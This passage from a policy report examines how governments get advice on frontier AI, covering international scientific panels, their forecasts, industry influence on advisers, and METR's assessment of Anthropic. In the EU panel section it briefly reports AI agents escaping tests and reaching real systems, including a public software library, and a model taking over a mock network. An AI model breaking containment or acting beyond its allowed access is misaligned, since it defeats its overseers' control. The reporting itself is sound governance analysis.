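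Horizon's critics have the same difficulty, because senators who asked for an AI fellow were probably more interested in AI than those who did not, so simply comparing their bills would mislead. A programme with more requests than fellows could assign some fellows by lottery. Researchers could then compare the bills, witnesses and amendments of offices that got a fellow with those of offices that did not.

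## International scientific panels: shared assessments and their delay

Few governments can borrow an engineer from a frontier lab, and even fewer can test a model themselves. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body, found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Their ministers rely on evidence that others have gathered, and an international panel can assess that evidence once on behalf of all these countries.

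There are now three such panels. The International AI Safety Report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do and how it might cause harm. The EU's scientific panel helps officials enforce the AI Act, and the UN's panel assesses the benefits of AI as well as its risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, chairs the report, is a member of the EU panel and co-chairs the UN panel.

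### How the International AI Safety Report is made

Britain commissioned Bengio to produce the report after the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), he decides what the report covers, chooses the writers and senior advisers, and has the final say on wording.

The writers draft each edition from existing research, including some that has not been peer-reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait for review. A panel of government nominees then comments on the drafts, meeting at least twice per edition. A secretariat collects the comments, and Bengio tries to get the nominees to agree, making the decision himself if they can't. The nominees see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their view printed in a footnote or an appendix. In the interim edition, Ireland's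 nominee recorded a worry that some of the language made the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did.

The UK government said it drew on the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. But governments approve that panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, and each assessment cycle takes five to seven years.

The national nominees to Bengio's report can object but not veto, which matters because some of them have interests to protect. In a July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, Japan's nominee is Hiroaki Kitano, Sony's chief technology officer, and Mexico's is the managing director of a company called LobsterTel. Most of the others were academics or officials, such as Canada's chief science adviser. Sony doesn't build frontier models, so Kitano's position is less awkward than that of the frontier labs that also reviewed the 2026 edition.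 Readers can see who commented on the drafts but not what changed as a result.

The US nominee on that list was Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Commerce Department. The 2026 edition came out without listing her as a contributor. Under the climate panel's rules, by contrast, a reluctant government can delay a summary by objecting to its sentences.

The report is more independent of the AI industry than of the UK government. Nine of the 14 secretariat staff named in October 2025 worked at AISI, and the UK government (2025) has agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the report has a long-term international host. The writers came mainly from universities and research groups, and none worked for a frontier lab. One was from Apollo Research, which has tested unreleased models for OpenAI and so needs the labs' cooperation.

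### Predictions from 2024 to 2026

The interim report of May 2024 described the whole range of opinion on the pace of progress. Bengio's team wrote that progress might be very slow or very rapid, even in the near future, and that experts disagreed about whether making models bigger would keep making them much better. This was an honest account of opinion at the time, but no outcome could have proved it wrong. Like the British government's scenarios for 2030, it gave ministers no idea which future the experts thought more likely.

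The first full report, in January 2025, kept a similar range. Its writers finished on 5 December 2024, in time to cover o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On 20 December, OpenAI announced results for o1's successor, o3, which did far better on difficult tests of programming and science. Bengio added a note to the front saying that AI had gained capabilities since his team finished writing, that progress might stay fast or speed up, and that this could have profound implications for the risks.

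Bengio could add the note because he had the final say over the text. A panel that needed every government's approval would probably have had to leave it out or delay publication. But the report came out on 29 January, 40 days after OpenAI's announcement, so anyone following the field already knew what the note said.

Later that year the team began publishing shorter "key updates" between editions. In the foreword to the first, Bengio explained that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*). The October update covered capabilities, and the November update covered safeguards and how companies manage risk.

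The October update explained that many of the biggest recent gains had come from training models to reason step by step and giving them more computing power to answer each question. It also described a dispute over whether this was "genuine reasoning". The evidence in favor included gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but in some studies models failed once problems passed a certain complexity, or lost as much as 65% of their performance when researchers reworded the questions. Bengio and colleagues did not take a side, and called it an open question whether these flaws would limit how useful the models were in practice.

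That last question was the one that mattered to a minister, because a model doesn't have to reason in any deep sense to break into a hospital's network. The assessment was right to separate the philosophical dispute from the practical one, but it could have said how likely the flaws were to persist.

The update puts an asterisk beside a source if an AI company published it or if company researchers made up at least half of its authors. Three of the five studies it cites as reasons to doubt AI models' reasoning have an asterisk, so company research is sometimes critical of the technology. Few government advisers make it this easy to see how much of their evidence comes from the industry.

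Even the short updates went out of date quickly. According to the October update, the best models in August 2025 could answer about 26% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields. By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, although it let the model use tools.

For the February 2026 edition, Bengio's team narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, partly because the new UN panel would cover AI's wider effects. They also made their most testable forecast so far, about the length of software tasks that AI could complete with an 80% success rate. The table compares this forecast with a claim from the interim report and one from the UN panel.

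| Published | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | If trends continued, some models would be trained with 40 to 100 times the computing power of 2023's largest by the end of 2026 | Hard to check, since leading labs rarely publish these figures |
| February 2026 | If trends continued, AI would complete software tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030 | METR measured about three hours in May 2026 |
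| July 2026 (UN panel) | If trends continued, AI agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks | Models could finish tasks of about a work week by November 2026 |

The 2024 claim included a date and a number, but it was about what goes into a model rather than what the model can do, so a minister couldn't have used it to work out what to prepare for. It also drew attention to bigger training runs shortly before reasoning models improved in a different way.

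The February 2026 claim comes closest to anticipation, because it named an ability, gave dates and went directly to governments. But it predicted much slower progress than occurred. Bengio's team estimated that the best models could handle tasks of about half an hour, and that this length was doubling every seven months. At that rate, models would take 18 months to reach three hours, so an official relying on the estimate would have planned for 2027. METR published its three-hour figure, for an early version of Mythos, three months after the report. Part of the error came from the starting point, since models had already passed half an hour by the time governments read the estimate.

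The same edition was accurate about hacking but gave little warning of what came next. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI could automate more and more of an attack but could not yet carry one out alone from start to finish. Two months later, Mythos took over AISI's undefended mock company network. That didn't disprove their claim about real attacks, but it gave any minister reassured by the words "not yet" reason to reconsider soon after publication.

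### Raising the alarm in Brussels

The EU's scientific panel has a power that the other two lack. It can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) and the Act itself lay down the procedure:

1. Members of the panel come to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.
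2. They write up the facts and their reasons, and give a contact at the company. They can do this on their own initiative and may ask for hearings to collect evidence.
3. At least half the members plus one must vote for the alert. On the present panel of 60, that means 31 people.
4. The panel sends the alert through a secure online system.
5. The AI Office decides what to do within two weeks. If it asks for more information, the two weeks do not start until it has received it.
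6. The AI Office either closes the alert or informs the member states' AI Board and uses its legal powers. It can demand documents, test the model, and ask the company to restrict or recall it. Three panel members then advise on the case.

The panel can therefore make officials consider a danger promptly, but it can't make them act on it. Most advisers can't even require prompt consideration. A British chief scientific adviser who warns a minister about a model, for example, has no right to an answer within two weeks.

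The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company, if a third of its members agree. But only the member leading the task and up to two colleagues may see what the company sends. The evidence for an alert could therefore be confidential material that at least 28 of the 31 members voting for it had never read. They would have to trust the colleagues who had, and might reasonably hesitate to accuse a large company on that basis. The Commission also pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they are not paid for work on alerts they start themselves.

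There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, describes the panel's work and mentions no alert. The rules don't clearly require the Commission to publish alerts, so a confidential one may exist.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025 that the European Commission planned to rely on qualified alerts from its scientific panel for a year, starting that August, until its full enforcement powers began. Applications to join the panel closed in September 2025, but the Commission did not appoint the members until 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The EU's early warning system therefore had no experts for ten of those twelve months, and Anthropic announced Mythos during that time.

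The panel's first notable work followed a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests and reached real computer systems. At a special meeting on 9 October, members discussed models escaping human control, AI that improves itself, and how far people can still monitor what models do. They then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered every case in which a model had broken containment and what each company had changed afterwards. Experts who know how labs run their tests can make such questions hard to evade, so this help may be more valuable than an alert. In late November, though, the panel was still deciding the scope of its first projects on cyber attacks, biological weapons and other risks.

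It is also unclear how far the AI Office could act on an alert about an unreleased model. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that companies' duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until they retire it. But the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori pointed out that the AI Act is product law, built around putting products on the market, and that applying it to models still in testing raises difficult questions. Companies do not always comply with the clearer duties either. Soares writes that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software.

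The panel's conflict rules are stricter than those for most government advisers. During their two-year terms, members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Their declarations of interest are public. The rules allow former lab staff, and the European Commission lists two former OpenAI employees, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, among the members. That seems a sensible compromise, because it lets the panel use people who know how labs operate without asking them to judge a current employer.

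### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. After an open call, the secretary-general proposed 40 members, whom the assembly approved in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Russia, China and the United States' European allies voted in favour (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026). The panel still includes two Americans, because members serve in a personal capacity rather than as government representatives.

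Members serve for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and they had to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest before their appointment. Unlike the EU, the UN does not exclude people who work for AI companies. Joëlle Barral, a research leader at Google DeepMind, is a member, as is Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business. They can explain how companies build AI, which a panel of professors might get wrong. But they also help assess products that one of them still works on. Disclosure is the main safeguard, so readers have to judge how much this matters.

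The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the vote. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026), and the members plan shorter briefs on particular topics before then. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and the members include specialists in human rights, health and children's lives online. The scope is therefore much wider than the Safety Report's, and includes African health workers and endangered languages as well as hacking.

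The panel relied on a study that found that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling every four to seven months. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies task length by about 11 and the faster one by 64. A government that prepared for the slower rate would be badly unprepared for the faster one. The panel didn't say which it thought more likely. Its conclusion that agents would "soon" manage tasks of days or weeks was already partly true, since METR had estimated in February that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take humans about 12 hours.

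The panel described an "evidence dilemma" that all such bodies face. Policymakers need evidence to act, but by the time it exists, it may be too late. This is a fair argument for acting on incomplete evidence and for publishing estimates before firm evidence is available.

### Agreement and speed

The best argument for taking the time to agree is that governments may trust the result even if they do not trust each other. A Chinese minister might dismiss an AISI report as British, and an American senator might dismiss a Chinese one, but in July 2025 China and the United States both had nominees on the panel commenting on Bengio's drafts. The panel's nominees are also responsible for promoting the findings at home. One of them, Mary Kerema, is an official in Kenya's ICT ministry. For a government without a testing institute, a free summary of the world's research, explained by one of its own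 officials, may be the best technical advice available.

Seeking agreement doesn't seem to have made the panels' language timid. The UN's experts, who include members from Russia, China and the United States, wrote that the gap between AI capabilities and ways of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They also wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI were lacking. But seeking agreement has probably made the panels' findings less precise, as it has on the national councils. Without the drafts, it is hard to tell whether anyone proposed a probability and lost the argument.

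How a panel views its subject can also narrow its advice before negotiations over wording begin. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responded to the January 2025 report by criticising its focus on technical ways to reduce risk. It argued that using a model safely depends on the organisations and people around it as well as on the model's reliability. This is a fair criticism of a report written largely by people who study AI models. A hospital that gives an accurate model too much authority could harm patients without any technical fault. However, Bengio's writers had a mandate to assess the science of advanced AI, and a much broader report would have taken even longer.

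Agreement between the panels is also weaker evidence than it looks. Besides Bengio, at least six contributors to the Safety Report sit on either the EU or the UN panel. Bengio's position on the risks was known before Britain appointed him, because he signed a public letter in 2023 calling for a pause in training more powerful systems. He has been open about this, and his independence from the companies is not in doubt. But if all three panels warn about the same danger, a minister should not count this as three separate confirmations, because their memberships overlap and they draw on much the same research.

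Researchers at Oxford University tried to design a UN panel that would be both quick and acceptable to governments. Their *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggests letting a political council change the wording of the annual report if two-thirds of its members agree. That would stop one country from blocking a sentence, as can happen in the climate panel, but it would also let a large enough group of governments remove a finding they disliked. The UN panel says it had full discretion over its first report, which is better for its credibility. Their *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggests that small working groups publish drafts twice a year, or whenever events require it, without waiting for the whole panel. This looks like the better of the two proposals. A draft about Mythos from six experts in April 2026 would have carried less authority than a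 report from 40, but it could have reached health ministries while they still had time to patch their systems.

The panels still work mostly from what companies and testers have made public, so publishing faster would not give them better evidence. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October 2026, Finland, Norway and 20 other countries were calling for an international body to monitor AI safety, with the EU's support. Unless that body can examine unreleased models, its experts will learn about the next jump in capabilities when everyone else does. Most of those models will belong to American companies, and in September the White House asked those companies to keep new models even from British testers.

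## How industry framing reaches advisers, and when it has been right

Few members of the international panels work for a frontier lab, but they all learn about new models largely from what the labs release. So even an adviser with no financial tie to the industry can absorb its framing of what AI can do and how to govern it. That framing has sometimes been right, so knowing that a belief came from a company isn't enough to decide whether a minister should act on it.

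*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, describes how the dependence begins when policymakers, knowing they lack expertise, seek it from dominant technology companies that have interests of their own. Frontier AI meets all three conditions under which the paper argues capture is most likely: the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

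### Four routes into advice

Companies can influence advisers through money and careers, control of access and data, agenda-setting, and a shared outlook. Each of these leaves evidence, but an innocent process can leave very similar evidence.

| Route | What would show it at work | What would look the same but be innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Money and careers | An adviser's position moves towards a company's after job talks or an investment | The adviser already held that view, and the company hired them partly because of it |
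| Control of access and data | A company shares reassuring results and withholds worrying ones of the same kind | It withholds both kinds, because rivals or criminals could use them |
| Setting the agenda | Subjects that outsiders raised disappear after company briefings, with no recorded reason | The company noticed a serious problem before anyone else |
| Shared outlook | Officials believe a claim more readily from a lab than from an equally well-informed outsider | The evidence persuaded both the lab and the officials |

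Money and careers are the easiest route to document and to over-interpret. Eric Schmidt invested in AI companies while he chaired the US security commission, and Matt Clifford joined Anthropic 13 months after he left Downing Street. Both facts are good reasons for stricter rules, but nobody has published a draft or memo showing that either man changed his advice to suit a company.

People can misjudge who controls access to a model. Ruberry reported that Anthropic refused to give AISI its latest model in September 2026. Before the White House's role became public, the company seemed to be avoiding a test.

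Agenda-setting is harder to notice because a company can influence what officials work on by saying only true things. An official who spends a year on engineered viruses has less time for biased hiring software. Still, the lab heads who warned Rishi Sunak in 2023 were right that models would become dangerous in the hands of hackers. The summit he held that autumn could therefore have been successful agenda-setting, a sensible response to a real danger, or both.

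The legal scholar James Kwak called the last route "cultural capture". *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2013) is about American financial regulators who, before the crash of 2008, came to believe that deregulating banks was in the public interest. In ProMarket's summary of his three mechanisms, regulators lean towards the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. This can happen without a bribe or a job offer, even when everyone involved is sincere.

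Kwak acknowledges that cultural capture is hard to prove. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), he wrote that the difficult part was telling it apart from "plain old ideology", since a regulator may simply believe in free markets. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he conceded that regulatory decisions always have more than one sufficient cause and that useful data, such as whose children go to school together, is scarce.

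A government could at least test whether a source's status affects how much officials trust a claim. It could give two groups of officials the same claim, attribute it to a lab engineer for one group and to a university researcher for the other, and ask how much they believed it. Some difference would be reasonable if the claim were about the lab's own model, but a large difference on a question such as how AI will affect schools would suggest that status was swaying them.

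### What the capture studies found

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is the most careful study of these routes in AI policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, along with four in Europe. They did not approach anyone who worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose AI. They counted industry influence as capture only if it had led to a policy against the public interest, so heavy lobbying alone would not qualify.

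| Channel of influence | Interviews that called it important, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private dinners | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Information management, such as withholding facts about a model | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

These counts measure what experts had noticed, which may differ from what changed policy. The interviewer showed people a table of possible mechanisms before asking which mattered, which probably made some easier to recall. The sample was also small and not random. Even so, agenda-setting came up in nearly four times as many interviews as donations, which suggests that a government relying only on financial disclosure would miss much of what worries the people closest to the process.

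Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured. They would also have struggled to agree on a test for capture, because together they named 14 different goals for regulation. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, and one of them thought the idea made no sense when a training run might already cost a billion dollars.

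Officials who can't test a model have little to say in reply when companies invoke their technical expertise in meetings. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics. Another interviewee, an expert at a research organisation, said that some executives contrast "the builders", who supposedly understand AI and aren't afraid of it, with outdated outsiders.

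The same staffer said that technical experts in congressional offices sometimes make the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. This may be because experts trained in industry bring its outlook with them, or because some extreme proposals are badly designed and the office now has someone who can recognize the flaws.

No interviewee thought regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in finance. But in early 2024 hardly anyone was regulating general-purpose AI, and the testing institutes were only a few months old. AISI has since filled senior posts with people from the labs, so the question is worth asking again.

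In a larger and more critical 2026 study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues identified 249 instances of what they classed as capture mechanisms. The most common types were influence over how people discuss and understand AI, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The most common accompanying argument was that regulation stifles innovation. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they also found donations, former policymakers taking jobs at AI companies, and retaliation against whistleblowers and researchers.

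Birhane and colleagues call the situation an emergency, whereas Wei and colleagues warned against concluding that companies had already captured AI policy. The two teams disagree more about the definition of capture than about the facts. Birhane's team counts the use of a mechanism of influence as capture, while Wei's also requires a harmful result. Neither method shows how often companies tried to influence a decision and failed. Both teams found that companies influence policy mainly through ideas and information, which advisers also supply.

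*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies may try to sway an AI regulator to protect themselves from automation. An adviser who avoids the labs and consults only the professions that AI threatens would still be exposed to the influence of several other interest groups.

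### METR's assessment and the redacted evidence

METR's investigation of Anthropic in 2026 is the best-documented example of a company controlling evidence, partly because Anthropic was unusually open. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied computing power, staffing, the use of AI and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

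The main measurement METR could publish uses an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI's own contribution to AI research explained about 80% of the acceleration.

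If progress runs at 1.1 times its earlier pace, a minister's old plans are nearly good enough, but at 2.9 times, a year brings almost three years' worth of progress. METR narrowed the range partly with evidence that Anthropic then redacted. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR as saying that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

The investigation also showed that a company can give a misleading impression without saying anything false. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was defensible, especially since Anthropic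 thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But an official who read only the public version would have been less worried than one who read both.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company's explanation, that the details could help its rivals, is plausible but hard to distinguish from a wish to avoid alarming regulators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR to be implying that the redacted evidence strengthened the case that AI R&D is accelerating. If so, the facts most useful to a rival would also be the most alarming to a regulator, and a company with either motive would redact them.

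Anthropic's conduct elsewhere counts in its favour. METR (2026) concluded in May that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and loosely framed questions. Anthropic later gave METR much more access. In October it could also have vetoed or redacted Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but it redacted nothing. However, those reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had less confidential information to reveal.

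Parliament has begun to test the commercial argument. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. The letter said the material was too commercially sensitive and called the loss of outside verification "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". The same day, in a letter with the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

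His second request is harder to refuse, because fear of helping rivals is a good reason not to publish a document, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a few people who have promised not to share it. Anthropic might reasonably doubt that a committee of MPs can keep it confidential, in which case AISI's staff could read it on the committee's behalf.

METR's involvement doesn't remove a government's dependence on Anthropic. METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. METR has also worked on risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and these companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. Before the assessment came out, Ajeya Cotra of METR argued in a personal capacity, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that nobody can develop safety standards by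 relying on opaque judgment, and that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify.

### Three accusations against the companies

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark by accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said it was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

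Economists have taken this kind of suspicion seriously since George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often welcome regulation because it keeps newcomers out. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford lawyers and safety tests that a start-up can't. If it also persuades ministers that AI is terrifying, it may get rules that only it and a few rivals can meet.

The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the accusation and stressed his common ground with Vice President JD Vance, while the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, 2025). The best reply to the accusation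 is that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had just supported, places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts nearly every start-up from those duties.

Later events also made the alleged strategy look unwise. The export controls of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off its newest models for all customers. A firm that talks up the danger of its products can't control how a frightened government responds. This doesn't prove that Anthropic's motives were pure, but Sacks's accusation was about motive, and Mythos was good at hacking regardless of what Anthropic hoped to gain by saying so.

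A second accusation is that companies exaggerate what AI can do to attract customers and investors. In November 2025 Anthropic published a survey in which its heaviest users of AI reported a median doubling of their productivity. A commenter in a LessWrong thread, *wunan's Shortform*, wrote "I basically just don't believe it," citing METR's finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed afterward that they had been about 20% faster.

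People's impressions of how much AI speeds up work still differ from measurements. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR, which treated the polls as very loose evidence, found the company's models improving about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, since a faster programmer still has to wait for a training run to finish. But a salesperson would rather quote the larger figure, and an official who doesn't know the difference may repeat it to a minister.

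Companies also face the opposite accusation, that they play down risks to avoid rules. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private. In 2022, for example, OpenAI argued to EU officials that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, and in May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to license advanced AI. The companies can fairly answer that supporting regulation doesn't commit them to every draft of it, and that GPT-3 was much weaker than the models Altman wanted to license. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" is a better example, because it was a factual claim and the private version was more alarming.

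One company could be guilty of all three, since an investor, a senator and a safety regulator each want to hear something different. Advisers can check for this by comparing what a company tells each audience. Its statements to investors are especially useful because misleading investors can lead to legal penalties, whereas misleading a minister in a briefing usually carries no penalty.

### Executives' forecasts against events

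Amodei's forecast about code is the best known. On 10 March 2025 he told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve.

The 90% forecast therefore had until 10 September 2025 to come true. He was wrong about the software industry as a whole, since even Google, which had every reason to use AI heavily, said that autumn that AI generated nearly half of its code. In October 2025 Amodei said that the forecast had already come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. A year later, according to Infobae, the company reported in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026. That is firmer evidence, but it comes a year after his deadline and covers only the company that makes the tool.

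Amodei named the right ability but put the date too early. A minister who took his forecast literally would have expected upheaval among programmers in 2025, but dismissing it as a sales pitch would have left the minister unprepared for 2026. The forecast also covered less of an engineer's job than it seemed to, because engineers who no longer type code still decide what to build and still check the result.

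Amodei did better with a warning he gave directly to legislators. In July 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee there was a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. Nobody has publicly shown that a model made an attack possible, but he had forecast a risk, and AISI's studies of novices had found evidence of it by December 2025, within his window. He gave no probability, a flaw his warning shares with most official ones. He also asked for a testing regime for powerful models, but the accuracy of his forecast about biology isn't evidence that this was the right remedy.

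Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. By December, agents could do programming tasks that would take a person about half a day, so the first prediction was reasonable. The second is nearly impossible to judge, because "materially" could mean almost anything and he said only that it might happen.

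These three famous forecasts are not a fair sample, because people remember bold forecasts and two of the three came from the same man. But they suggest that executives can be better at predicting which ability AI will gain next than when it will arrive. Their companies have access to unreleased models, which helps them identify the ability, but also have products to sell, which may lead them to expect it too soon.

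### The cost of disbelief

An official who discounted everything AI companies said in 2026 could have underestimated the pace of progress. Ryan Greenblatt, a respected independent researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Six weeks before METR published its assessment, Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 or more. If an official had halved the claimed gain, to 1.25, they would have planned for 15 months' worth of progress at the old rate over a year, when METR's main measurement implied about 23.

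METR's result is uncertain, and the sceptics may still be right, since 1.3 is within the range METR would not have found surprising. But other people with no commercial interest in AI have made similar mistakes. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning the Olympiad gold medal that it won three years later.

An official who applies a flat discount also assumes that companies always exaggerate. Anthropic's public statement in August 2026 was lower than its private estimate warranted, so discounting it would have made it less accurate. The staff polls that October needed a very large discount, so a flat one would barely have corrected them.

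Advisers could instead decide separately how much to trust each kind of claim. Twice a year, they could ask every lab for the probability that its models will pass particular tests by particular dates, and keep the answers confidential until those dates have passed. After a few rounds, they would know which companies tend to predict progress too early or too late, and on what subjects. An adviser judging only by Amodei's code forecast might believe him about what is coming but add up to a year to the date, though it would take many more forecasts to justify that as a rule.
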